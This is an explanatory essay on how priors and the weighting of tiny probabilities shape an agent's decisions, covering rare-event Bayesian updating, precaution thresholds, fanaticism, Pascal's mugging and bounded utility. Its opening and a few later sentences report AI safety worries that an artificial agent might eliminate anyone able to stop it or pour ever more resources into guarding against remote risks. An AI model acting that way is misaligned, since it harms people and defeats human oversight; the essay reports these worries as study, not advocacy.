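# How priors and the weighting of tiny risks shape what artificial agents do

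## What priors and probability weights do in a decision

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will follow from its choices. An agent is anything that picks actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a company or a program that trades shares. To choose under uncertainty, it needs initial beliefs and a rule for how much an outcome should count given how likely it is. The details of both rarely matter much for everyday risks, but they can determine the decision when the chance of a danger is one in ten thousand or one in a million. An artificial agent might have beliefs and rules quite unlike a person's. Some writers on AI safety worry that such an agent would devote large resources to guarding against something that will never happen, or would conclude that its safest course is to get rid of anyone who could conceivably stop it. How seriously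 to take this worry depends a good deal on a few quantities that are simple to define.

### Updating a belief

Suppose an agent wonders whether some hypothesis H is true. The probability it gives H before it sees a certain piece of evidence E is its prior. The probability it gives H afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule links the two:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [ P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H) ]

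The upright bar means "given". The top of the fraction is the chance that H is true and the evidence turns up, and the bottom is the chance that the evidence turns up whether or not H is true. Evidence therefore favours H only to the extent that it is more likely when H is true than when H is false.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a case from Smith's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after the test had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. The disorder affects about 1 newborn in 250,000, and the test catches 99.9% of the babies who have it. From the test's record and the views of medical experts, they put the chance of a false positive at 1 in 14,000. Out of 250,000 newborns, about one has the disorder and will almost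 surely test positive, and about 18 healthy ones will test positive by mistake. A baby who tests positive is thus one of about 19, and the chance that she has the disorder is 5.3%. The positive result raised the odds of the disorder about 14,000-fold, but the prior was so low that the disorder remained unlikely.

The figure of 1 in 14,000 needed its own prior, because nobody had yet seen a false positive. Someone who took that record literally would put the false-positive rate at zero, which would mean the baby was certainly ill. Someone more cautious might use the Rule of Three, which sets the 95% upper confidence limit at 3/n for the rate of an event that has not occurred in n trials. That lowers the chance of illness to under 2%. This cautious-looking false-positive rate understates the danger to the child, as Winkler and colleagues point out, so choosing a cautious number does not reliably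 make the conclusion safer.

### When a precaution pays

An agent needs more than beliefs to choose an action. Under the classical rule, expected utility, it scores each option by multiplying the value it places on each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) restates this rule in order to amend it. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of paying 500, and otherwise nothing, has an expected payoff of 5. An agent that ranks options by expected payoff alone is called risk-neutral, and it would be indifferent between the ticket and a sure 5.

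Weather forecasters have applied this to precautions since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out their model for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Protection costs C, whether or not the bad weather comes. Without protection, bad weather causes a loss L. If the probability of bad weather is p, then going without protection costs pL on average, and protection pays when pL is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

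protect when p > C/L

The ratios that Richardson collects from studies of real businesses are mostly small: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should therefore protect the crop whenever the chance of rain is above 3%. When the chance is just above 3%, protection will be unneeded about 97 times in 100 but is still the right policy, so it can be rational to guard against something that will probably not happen.

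The rule assumes that the user is risk-neutral and that the probabilities are calibrated, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. It also assumes that protection works completely; if it averts only half of the loss, the threshold doubles. Finally, C has to include every downside of the precaution for the agent, which is easy to work out for a tarpaulin and much harder when the precaution affects other people.

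### A thousand quiet days

Suppose an agent faces a hazard that might strike on any given day. A day's protection costs 1 and the loss is 10,000, so the threshold for buying protection is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a strike that day. The agent has watched for 1,000 days without a strike and must decide whether to pay for protection tomorrow.

It does not know the daily risk, so its prior has to be spread over all the values which the risk could take. Statisticians often use the Beta distribution for this, a family of curves fixed by two positive numbers, a and b. Winkler and colleagues give a handy way to read them: a Beta(a, b) prior is worth as much as having already seen the event a times in a + b trials. Updating is then just addition. After n days without the event the prior Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the chance that the event happens on the next day is the average of that new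 curve:

risk tomorrow = a / (a + b + n)

Beta(1, 1) treats every daily risk from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and people often choose it because they do not want to take sides. Beta(0.001, 1) leans very heavily towards zero. Applied to the same hazard, the two priors give these results:

| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.001, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk on the first day | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Estimated risk after 1,000 quiet days | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
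| Expected loss per day without protection | about 10 | about 0.01 |
| Pay 1 for protection tomorrow? | yes | no |
| Quiet days until protection stops paying | about 10,000 | 9 |

Both agents have seen the same thousand days and calculated correctly. They have the same costs, stakes and decision rule, so their disagreement comes entirely from their priors. If nothing happens, the agent with the Beta(1, 1) prior will keep paying for about another 24 years.

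Neither prior looks sensible. Beta(1, 1) puts half of its probability on daily risks above 50%, which would mean a disaster at least every other day on average. Winkler and colleagues object that, for rare events, the usual "noninformative" priors contain beliefs that nobody holds. Beta(0.001, 1) instead puts too much probability on tiny risks. Before observing anything, an agent with this prior is 99% sure that the daily risk is below the threshold and 79% sure that it is below 1 in 10 to the power of 100. Kerman criticises a similar prior, Beta(a, a) with a close to zero, as excessively informative, because one uneventful trial can make an agent practically certain that the risk is negligible.

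Winkler and colleagues propose using a prior that reflects what is already known. Their example is a contrast agent, which doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. Doctors have given a new one to 167 patients without any such reaction. The Rule of Three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent, while the observed rate is zero. Winkler and colleagues instead choose a prior whose average equals the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the true risk is less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk for the next one is 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's. A doctor would lean toward the old agent on the 1.8% figure but toward the new one on the 0.022% estimate.

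That works because the doctor can start from what is known about the old product. An artificial agent in an unfamiliar world may have nothing comparable, so some theorists have proposed starting from universal priors, which spread belief over all computable environments.

### Where an overreaction comes from

The agent that puts the daily risk at 1 in a million has an expected loss of 0.01 a day, a hundredth of the price of protection. Another agent in the same position might still pay for protection. An onlooker who agrees with those figures might call this an overreaction, but the payment could have several explanations.

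The other agent may believe that the risk is higher than 1 in 10,000. The dispute is then about facts and priors, and more evidence could in principle resolve it. Or the agent may agree about the risk but regard the loss as worse than 1,000,000. In that case, evidence about how often the hazard strikes will not change its view much, and it need not be mistaken, since it may have more to lose. Loss aversion, the human tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, has a similar effect because it makes the loss matter more without changing its probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that their typical subject weighted a loss a little over twice as much as an equal gain.

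The remaining possibility is probability weighting, in which the agent accepts that the chance is 1 in a million and that the loss is 10,000, but gives the loss more than a millionth of its full weight. This can happen even when nobody disputes the probability, as with dice or a lottery. All three possibilities lead to the same purchase, so an observer can't tell them apart from the purchase alone. The observer would have to ask the agent for its probability estimate, or state the odds and vary the stakes.

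Tversky and Kahneman did the latter with people. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford and had them choose, over three one-hour sessions, between gambles with stated odds and a series of sure amounts. From the choices they worked out what each gamble was worth to each student. The median student treated a 1% chance of winning $200 as worth $10, when its expected payoff is $2, and treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as being as bad as a sure loss of $14, when the expected loss is $4. To describe the pattern they replaced the probability p with a decision weight w(p):

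w(p) = p^γ / [ p^γ + (1 − p)^γ ]^(1/γ)

When γ (gamma) is 1, the weight equals the probability. As γ falls, the curve gives small probabilities more weight and becomes flatter in the middle. The median value of γ was 0.61 for gains. With p = 0.01, the numerator is 0.01^0.61, or about 0.0603, and the denominator is about 1.090, so a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%. For losses, the median γ was 0.69, which makes a 1% chance count as about 4.0%. Under the rule for precautions, a person facing a 1% risk would therefore pay up to about 4% of the loss for protection, while a risk-neutral agent would stop at 1%. Larger probabilities are underweighted. With γ at 0.61, an even chance counts as only about 42%.

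The curve is decent evidence about how people treat a 5% chance but close to no evidence about how they treat a one-in-a-million chance. The lowest probability in the experiment was 1%, ten thousand times higher than one in a million, and Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only between 5% and 95%. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. If the curve did extend to one in a million, whether the agent in the example bought protection would depend on γ. With γ at 0.69 the risk would count for about 72 times its size, which is not quite enough to make the agent buy, and with γ at 0.61 it would count for about 219 times, which is more than enough. Researchers have since looked for the same kind of curve in the choices of language models.

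### Why rare events are the hard case

Students of Bayesian statistics often learn not to worry about priors because, as *What NOT to do when considering priors*, a section of an online textbook, explains, the prior generally matters less as the sample grows. This is true for common events. For example, two people with different priors about a coin will more or less agree after a few hundred tosses.

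The reassurance is only half right for an event that has not happened yet. In the example above, both estimates fall towards zero as the quiet days pile up, so the absolute gap between them shrinks. But their ratio grows from about 500 on the first day to about 1,000 after 1,000 quiet days, where it stays. The ratio can matter far more than the absolute gap because the threshold for buying protection against a catastrophe is itself a tiny probability. If the hazard struck on day 1,001, one agent would put the risk at about 1 in 500 and the other at about 1 in 1,000, and both would buy protection. However, for the dangers people worry about most, even one occurrence may be unacceptable.

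Weather forecasters face a milder form of the same data shortage. They estimate the chance of a storm by running a simulation many times from slightly different starting points and counting the share of runs in which the storm appears. In an idealised study, Richardson found that going from 10 runs to 50 benefited every kind of user. For a rare event, though, users with a low C/L ratio could keep benefiting from more runs, up to several hundred. Fifty runs are too few to distinguish a 1 in 500 chance from no chance, and the users with the most at stake need that distinction.

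An agent can also cut off its own supply of data. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, studied the hot stove effect, named after the cat that burns itself once and, as Fujikawa retells it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency*, won't jump on a cold stove either. Even a learner that isn't especially timid returns to the options it rates highly, so it soon finds out if it has overrated one, but it avoids the options it rates poorly and never finds out if it has underrated one. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners that only try the disliked option less often. An agent that avoids what it fears will therefore tend to discover the risks it underestimated and go on exaggerating others.

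Studies of fear in people suggest the same. Normally a learned fear fades when the warning signal keeps appearing and nothing bad follows, which psychologists call extinction. The introduction to *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* cites laboratory work in which extinction was less effective when people could avoid the threat during it. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, report that easy avoidance can persist despite extinction of the fear behind it. In the rat study itself, however, past avoidance did not impair later extinction learning. That would fit the view that avoidance hinders learning by hiding the evidence at the time rather than by lastingly damaging the ability to learn, though rats and conditioned fears are very different from a program that computes expected utilities.

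Removing the source of a supposed danger is the most complete form of avoidance. After a thousand quiet days, the agent with the Beta(1, 1) prior would consider a permanent removal worthwhile at a cost of 5,000, because it otherwise expects to buy protection for about 9,000 more days at a cost of 1 each. The agent with the Beta(0.001, 1) prior would refuse, because it expects to lose at most about 90 over the same period by doing nothing. If the first agent removes the source, it will not find out whether it needed to, because every later day will be quiet whether or not the danger was real. A quiet day then has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis, so Bayes' rule leaves the posterior equal to the prior. If the agent had instead kept buying protection by the day, and had been able to see whether the hazard struck, its estimate would have kept falling.

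## The case for giving tiny probabilities their full weight

An agent that puts the daily risk of a 10,000 loss at one in a million has no reason to pay 1 a day for protection. If the loss were 10 billion, the same agent should pay up to 10,000 a day. Under the rule for precautions, an agent must guard against a danger if the loss is big enough, however low the probability. Philosophers call the general form of this idea fanaticism, and some defend it.

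### What fanaticism claims

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, states the thesis for both good and bad outcomes. In its positive form, for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure gain. In its negative form, for any sure loss and any probability above zero, some finite disaster is so bad that accepting the sure loss is better than running that risk.

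Under fanaticism, for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. This doesn't imply that any particular prize, such as a trillion lives, is large enough for a particular bet. Someone might also accept only the negative form of fanaticism, refusing every wild gamble for gain but still insisting on making sacrifices to avert remote catastrophes. The negative form is the one that matters for an agent worried about threats.

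Expected utility implies both forms if utility has no ceiling and no floor. Let the sure gain have utility u. A prize of utility U, won with probability p, has an expected utility of pU, which is greater than u whenever

U > u/p

If a sure payoff u is worth 100 and the probability p of winning a prize is one in a trillion, the gamble has the higher expected value whenever the prize is worth more than 100 trillion. Without a ceiling on value, there is always such a prize. The same reasoning applies to losses. The rule "protect when p > C/L", where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss, can be rewritten as L > C/p, and nothing limits L. A bounded utility function would block the argument. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call the version for gains recklessness and point out that an agent maximising expected value is reckless exactly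 when value has no upper bound.

Giving tiny probabilities less weight makes little difference here. An agent that gave a one-in-a-trillion chance only a thousandth of its proper weight would still take the gamble if the prize were a thousand times larger. To refuse the gamble however large the prize, it would have to give the chance no weight at all.

### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, starts with a donor who has $2,000 to give. One charity would spend the money on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, people could use positronium to run happy minds forever, an idea that goes back to the physicist Freeman Dyson. Donating to the second charity has a tiny chance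 of creating infinitely many happy lives.

Wilkinson allows the chance to be as low as 1 in 10^100. The research still has the higher expected value, as long as each extra happy life adds the same value. This would also be true if the number of future lives were finite but large enough, or if the bednets saved a billion people instead of one.

Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive himself, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one without risk. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested, by contrast, gave a 1% chance several times its due weight. If people err in both directions at 1%, their intuitions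 about 1 in 10^100 are probably unreliable. This weakens an objection to fanaticism but doesn't give a reason to accept the view.

Most earlier defenders accepted such verdicts only because expected value theory required them. Wilkinson wants arguments that would also persuade someone who doubts that theory.

### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas tell the best-known of these arguments as a story about a devil. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. After 50,000 swaps the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, with a chance of less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night. If each swap cuts the chance by 1% instead, the slide is quicker:

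| Swaps made | Years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 37% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 2,292 | 10^2,292 | just under 1 in 10 billion |

Each swap looks worth making because it offers ten times the life for a 1% smaller chance. The argument needs two premises. The first is that, for some fixed percentage such as 1%, cutting the chance of a prize by that much is always worthwhile if the prize grows enough. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they imply that the last ticket is better than the first, and the chain of swaps can continue until the chance is as small as one likes. The percentage must be fixed because otherwise the cuts could shrink so fast that the chance never fell below, say, one half.

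The chain of swaps still works if extra years have diminishing value. Suppose the person values every tenfold increase in lifespan equally, and values the first year as much as one such increase. They would start refusing tenfold offers after about 100 swaps, but the devil could get them to accept again by offering a hundredfold increase. The same reasoning applies to losses. If a slightly less likely but vastly longer period of suffering is always worse than the one before, then a tiny chance of some enormous period of suffering is worse than a certain year of it.

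Someone who rejects fanaticism but keeps transitivity has to say that the chain breaks somewhere. Suppose it breaks at a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, so that a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number would be no better. Beckstead and Thomas improve this raffle in steps. The first step changes the prize to 10,000 lives in 99 wins out of 100 and 999 lives in the remaining win. The second changes these numbers to 100,000 and 998. Each step saves ten times as many people in 99% of wins and one fewer person in the other 1%. After 1,000 steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each step was an improvement, then by transitivity the final raffle is better than the original, which is what the critic denied.

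Wilkinson doesn't rest his case on the chain. He grants that a critic might reject the first premise and find the result only slightly counterintuitive. The later swaps also require judgements about chances of one in a billion, and he has just argued that intuition is poor at judging chances that small.

Wilkinson poses a dilemma. Suppose a critic holds that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives is never better than saving 100 for sure. The critic must then decide whether such a chance can be better than saving one life for sure. If it can, the critic's ranking reverses when all the numbers grow a hundredfold, even though every life still counts the same. If it can't, a one-in-a-billion chance of anything is no better than the most trivial sure gain. There must then be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that no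 prize at the lower one beats even a tiny prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. The reversal seems much easier to accept, since any agent with a bounded utility function can behave that way.

### Facts the agent cannot change

A stronger argument is that an agent which rejects fanaticism may have to consult facts that have nothing to do with its choice. Beckstead and Thomas give a general version. Take the critic's raffle again, but let the prizes be new happy lives. There are three possibilities about the world, and N can be any number:

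| | Probability 9.9% | Probability 0.1% | Probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives | none |
| Bold option | 1,000 + N lives | none | none |

The critic must say that the bold option is no better, however large N is. Suppose that the 1,000 lives in the first column are in another galaxy and will exist if that possibility is true, whatever the agent does. The cautious option then adds a 0.1% chance of 1,000 lives, and the bold option adds a 9.9% chance of N lives. If N is a trillion, the bold option offers a billion times as many lives with 99 times the probability, and the critic still can't call it better. If the other galaxy were certainly empty, the bold option would obviously be better. So the critic's agent needs to know about another galaxy before it can choose between options that affect only its own.

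Wilkinson makes a similar point about ancient Egypt, adapting an old objection from population ethics. If an outcome's value is the total of everything good that ever happens, it includes the lives of the ancient Egyptians. Some critics' rankings can change when every outcome improves by the same amount, so a donor who followed them might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity. Other critics avoid this problem because their rankings depend only on the differences between outcomes. Wilkinson's Indology objection is aimed at them, and it relies on uncertainty about how well life went in ancient India. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, the long shot can be at least as likely as the safe charity to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. That seems a decisive reason to choose the long shot, yet the donor knows that they would choose the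 safe charity whatever historians told them about India.

These arguments have most force against an agent that cares about the whole world. An agent whose goal concerns only its own portfolio or factory has no distant goods to add up, and could reject fanaticism without needing to know about ancient Egypt. Russell also found that the premises of the galaxy argument and the Indology argument become inconsistent once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Defenders can restrict the premises to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which are all the arguments need. But if a principle fails for infinite gambles, it is fair to ask why anyone should trust it for finite ones.

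### Ignoring many small risks at once

A vote or a safety measure usually changes a middling probability by a tiny amount. Real decisions are seldom a choice between a certain outcome and a very unlikely one. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a fully general refusal to give such tiny changes in probability much weight is untenable.

Ignoring tiny risks can lead to a certain loss through a series of choices that each seem better than the alternative. For example, a government might always prefer saving one life for sure to avoiding a one-in-a-million risk, whatever the stakes. It faces a million equally likely futures. An adviser proposes a measure that saves one life in every future but kills ten million people in future number 1, and the government agrees. The adviser then proposes a similar measure for each of the other futures, and the government agrees every time.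 Together, the million measures save a million lives and kill ten million people, whichever future occurs.

A government that maximised the expected number of lives saved would have refused the first measure, because it saves one life but causes ten deaths on average. Tarsney rules out the general policy by assuming only that preferences do not run in a circle, that a minimal principle about preferring better outcomes holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. This is a good argument against ignoring small risks one by one when there are very many of them. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a single tiny probability can outweigh anything, and Tarsney says that even a weak version of fanaticism requires significantly more contentious premises.

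### Pascal's mugging

The most famous objection to fanaticism is that it makes an agent easy to rob. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, on the forum LessWrong. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill so many people that the number could not be written out with all the atoms in the known universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in 2009. In his version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, and Pascal hands over the wallet when it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. The historical Pascal had argued that a chance of eternal happiness outweighs any worldly loss, but the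 mugger succeeds with a finite reward.

Suppose an agent counts each death as a loss of 1,000,000 and the stranger wants 5. The stranger first threatens 1,000 deaths. The agent puts the chance that refusing would cause them at 1 in 10^20, so refusing has an expected loss of 10^-11, and it walks away. What happens when the stranger names a bigger number depends on how fast the agent's probability falls:

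| Deaths threatened | Expected loss if the probability stays the same | If it falls tenfold for each hundredfold rise in deaths | If it falls tenfold for each tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-11 | 10^-11 | 10^-11 |
| 10^15 | 10 | 10^-5 | 10^-11 |
| 10^27 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^-11 |

The agent pays whenever the expected loss is above 5. The stranger gets the money by threatening 10^15 deaths in the first column and 10^27 in the second. The last column is the only one in which no threat gets the stranger the money.

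Defenders of fanaticism can therefore attribute the problem to the prior. The economist Robin Hanson suggested, in reply to Yudkowsky, that an agent should think it very unlikely that a random person can affect a huge number of others, and that this probability should fall as the number grows. Such a prior would produce the last column or something close to it. Yudkowsky objected that an agent with this prior would reject any theory on which it could affect vast numbers of people, even with overwhelming evidence. A prior chosen on other grounds also might not fall this fast. Universal priors, for example, may not, because a short program can describe an enormous number.

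Another reply is that the stranger might do the opposite of what they say and kill people only if paid. The value of paying depends on how much it lowers the chance of the deaths, so the two possibilities would cancel out if they were equally likely. But the stranger's words are presumably some evidence about what the stranger will do, and when the stakes are high enough, even a minute difference in probability is enough to settle whether to pay.

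An agent might also refuse because paying would attract more muggers. This is sensible when only a wallet is at stake, but if the expected loss from future muggings is finite, a larger threat can outweigh it too. The reply about priors is the most promising of the three, but an agent that relies on it is still fanatical. It refuses to pay because the threat is too improbable for its size, but it agrees that some larger threat of the same probability would be worth paying to avert.

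In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took such cases as a warning that a superintelligent machine with a flawed decision theory could be disastrous. The same problem could arise without a stranger, if an agent comes up with its own hypotheses about what might go wrong.

### The St. Petersburg game

An older puzzle makes trouble for fanaticism even when nobody is lying. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars. The expected payoff is

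1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows without limit, so a risk-neutral player should pay any price to play. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in a letter in 1713. His cousin Daniel wrote in 1738 that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

The puzzle has good answers when the prizes are money. A casino with about a billion dollars can't pay the larger prizes, which makes the game worth only about $30. An extra dollar also matters less to the rich. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, in which case a millionaire should pay at most $20.88. But the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the puzzle returns for any unbounded utility function if the prizes grow fast enough, for example if they are worth 2, 4, 8 units of utility and so on. Doubting that anyone could run such a game doesn't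 help much, because any fixed chance of playing it, however small, also has infinite expected utility.

A ticket for this game is worth more than any prize it can win, since every prize is finite. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an agent with two independent tickets. Whatever the second ticket wins, the agent would trade those winnings for the first ticket. This suggests that the first ticket is better than the second, but it can't be, because both are tickets for the same gamble.

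This can reduce the agent's winnings. Suppose it can choose either a double ticket, which pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, or a quadruple ticket, which pays 8, 16, 32 and so on for the same coin tosses. If it chooses the quadruple ticket, it may swap its winnings, after seeing them, for an ordinary ticket that depends on a different coin. The agent knows that it would swap, since it values an ordinary ticket above any finite winnings. Choosing the quadruple ticket therefore amounts to choosing an ordinary one, which is worse than the double ticket. So the agent takes the double ticket and wins half of what it would have won by taking the quadruple ticket and keeping the winnings.

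Beckstead and Thomas show that the underlying problem does not depend on expected utility. For any payoff, fanaticism implies that there is a second payoff so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for sure, a third so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for sure, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is then better than every one of its possible outcomes. The only way to avoid this result while keeping fanaticism and transitivity is to deny that a gamble which is at least as good as another whatever happens is at least as good overall.

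A defender can reply that the agent should commit in advance to keeping the quadruple winnings, though it would then have to stick to the plan even when it judges that swapping is better. A defender can also accept the loss and attribute it to the gamble being infinite. Many principles that work for finite cases fail for infinite ones, and perhaps no agent can be safe from every trap with infinitely many branches. This second reply is reasonable, but defenders who use it can hardly object when critics say the same about principles that favour fanaticism.

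Infinite payoffs cause a further difficulty. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a sure gain, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. So a fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite gain, and by the same reasoning would accept any finite loss to remove a chance of an infinite one. Wilkinson accepts this conclusion for the donor in Dyson's Wager. Beckstead and Thomas note that only definitive evidence that the infinite payoff is impossible would change such an agent's mind.

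## The case for capping or ignoring tiny probabilities

Maximizing expected utility leads to fanaticism if value can grow without limit and every probability above zero counts. Most critics therefore want to cap value or ignore sufficiently small probabilities. A more recent proposal does neither and requires only that the agent avoid options that are worse than another in a very strong sense, though this rules out more options than it first appears to.

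### A ceiling on utility

A utility function is bounded if no outcome can push it above some ceiling or below some floor. Suppose an agent wants to save lives, and its utility from saving n of them is

U(n) = 1,000 × n / (n + 1,000)

| Lives saved | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 9.90 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 999.0 |
| 10^50 | just under 1,000 |

For small numbers of lives, the utility is almost the same as the number saved, so the agent chooses much as a risk-neutral agent would. It prefers an even chance of saving ten people, which has an expected utility of 4.95, to saving one person for sure. But no outcome has a utility above 1,000, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people has an expected utility below 0.001, about a thousandth of the utility of saving one person for sure.

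If the ceiling is M, a prize won with probability p has an expected utility of at most pM. It can beat a sure gain of u only when

p > u/M

For a fanatic, a large enough prize can always make up for a small probability p. If the value of prizes is capped at a fixed M, no prize can make up for a p that is small enough. A floor on losses does the same for threats. If no disaster counts as a loss of more than 1,000,000 units of value, an agent asked to give up 5 units should do so only if that lowers the chance of disaster by more than 5 in a million, however many deaths Pascal's mugger threatens.

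The best argument for a ceiling on utility is that it removes the St. Petersburg paradox without changing the rest of expected utility theory. A ticket's expected utility is an average of what its prizes are worth, and with a ceiling that average is finite, so no ticket can be worth more than every prize it might pay. An agent that wins a large enough prize then has no reason to swap it for a fresh ticket.

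The standard axioms don't by themselves put a ceiling on utility. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson explain one of them, continuity, with a dial that sets the chance of getting the best of three outcomes instead of the worst. As the dial turns down from certainty, it must reach a point where the gamble is as good as the middle outcome. If the best outcome is an infinitely good heaven and the middle one is a dollar, there is no such point, because any nonzero chance of heaven is better than the dollar. Continuity therefore rules out infinite utilities, but it allows finite ones to be arbitrarily large. Decision theorists disagree about whether to require a ceiling as well.

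A ceiling doesn't have to imply that the billionth life matters less than the first, because the curve can describe an attitude to risk. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that someone who values all lives equally can satisfy the usual axioms while maximising the expectation of any function that rises with the number of lives saved. The axioms therefore give little guidance. They don't even require a person to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten.

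### What an agent near the ceiling prefers

Suppose the agent has saved a billion lives, which gives it a utility of about 999.999, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them will be lost. To remove that danger, the agent would give up about 500 million of those lives, whereas a risk-neutral agent would give up 1,000. The danger lowers its expected utility by 0.001, and the utility curve is so flat near the top that losing half the lives also lowers its utility by only 0.001. For the same reason, it would refuse a new one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, no matter how many more lives it could save by accepting.

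A ceiling on utility stops tiny chances of gain from dominating an agent's choices, but once the agent is doing well, tiny chances of loss can dominate them instead. AI safety writers similarly worry that agents with limited goals might spend ever more resources checking that they have succeeded. By contrast, an agent near a floor on utility already expects something close to the worst outcome, so it will hardly mind further disasters and will gamble on almost any chance of escape.

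A defender can reply that the ceiling was too low, but raising it makes the agent less protective and more willing to take long shots. With 10^15 in place of 1,000 in the formula, the agent with a billion lives would give up only about 1,000 of them to remove the danger, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough prize would also be worth nearly 1,000 lives. Hájek and Jackson make a similar point about Pascal's wager on eternal happiness. A finite reward would persuade everyone Pascal was addressing if it were large enough to persuade the person who thinks God least likely. A very high ceiling may therefore make no difference to the choices an agent actually faces.

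This seems to me a problem of design more than a refutation, although it is a hard one.

 

### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli answered the St. Petersburg problem by saying that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. An agent that follows it sets every sufficiently small probability to zero and then maximises expected utility as usual.

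An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold of one in a million values the St. Petersburg game at $19. The first 19 possible prizes each add a dollar to the expected payoff, and the chance of reaching the twentieth is slightly below the threshold. The agent also gives nothing to a mugger whose threat has a 1 in 10^20 chance of being real. The main attraction of a threshold over a ceiling on utility is that the agent can still value every life equally, so if it has saved a billion people, it will not sacrifice half of them to remove a tiny risk to the rest.

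The trouble starts when small risks recur. Suppose a hazard has a 5 in 10 million chance of striking on any given day. A strike would cost the agent 100 million, and protection costs 1 a day. The expected loss is 50 a day, so a risk-neutral agent buys protection. The discounting agent treats the chance as zero and declines, and does so again every morning. Over ten years, or 3,652 days, the chance of at least one strike is

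1 − (1 − 0.0000005)^3,652 ≈ 0.0018

or about 1 in 550. To save 3,652, the agent has accepted an expected loss of about 180,000. If someone had offered it the whole ten years of protection in advance for 3,652, it would have bought it, because 1 in 550 is far above the threshold.

Such an agent can also lose money for nothing. It might buy the ten-year cover and then, each morning, sell back that day's cover for a cent, because the day's risk is below the threshold. It would end up with no protection, having recovered less than $37 of the $3,652 it paid. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, and Petra Kosonen has argued that agents who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps.

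The agent could apply its threshold to a whole plan instead of to each day, but it would then need to know how long a plan is, since three days of this hazard are enough to cross the threshold. It would also need to know which risks to group together. A fire risk of two in a million, for example, might come from four sources with a one-in-two-million chance each. Depending on how finely it divides risks, the agent could ignore all of them or almost none.

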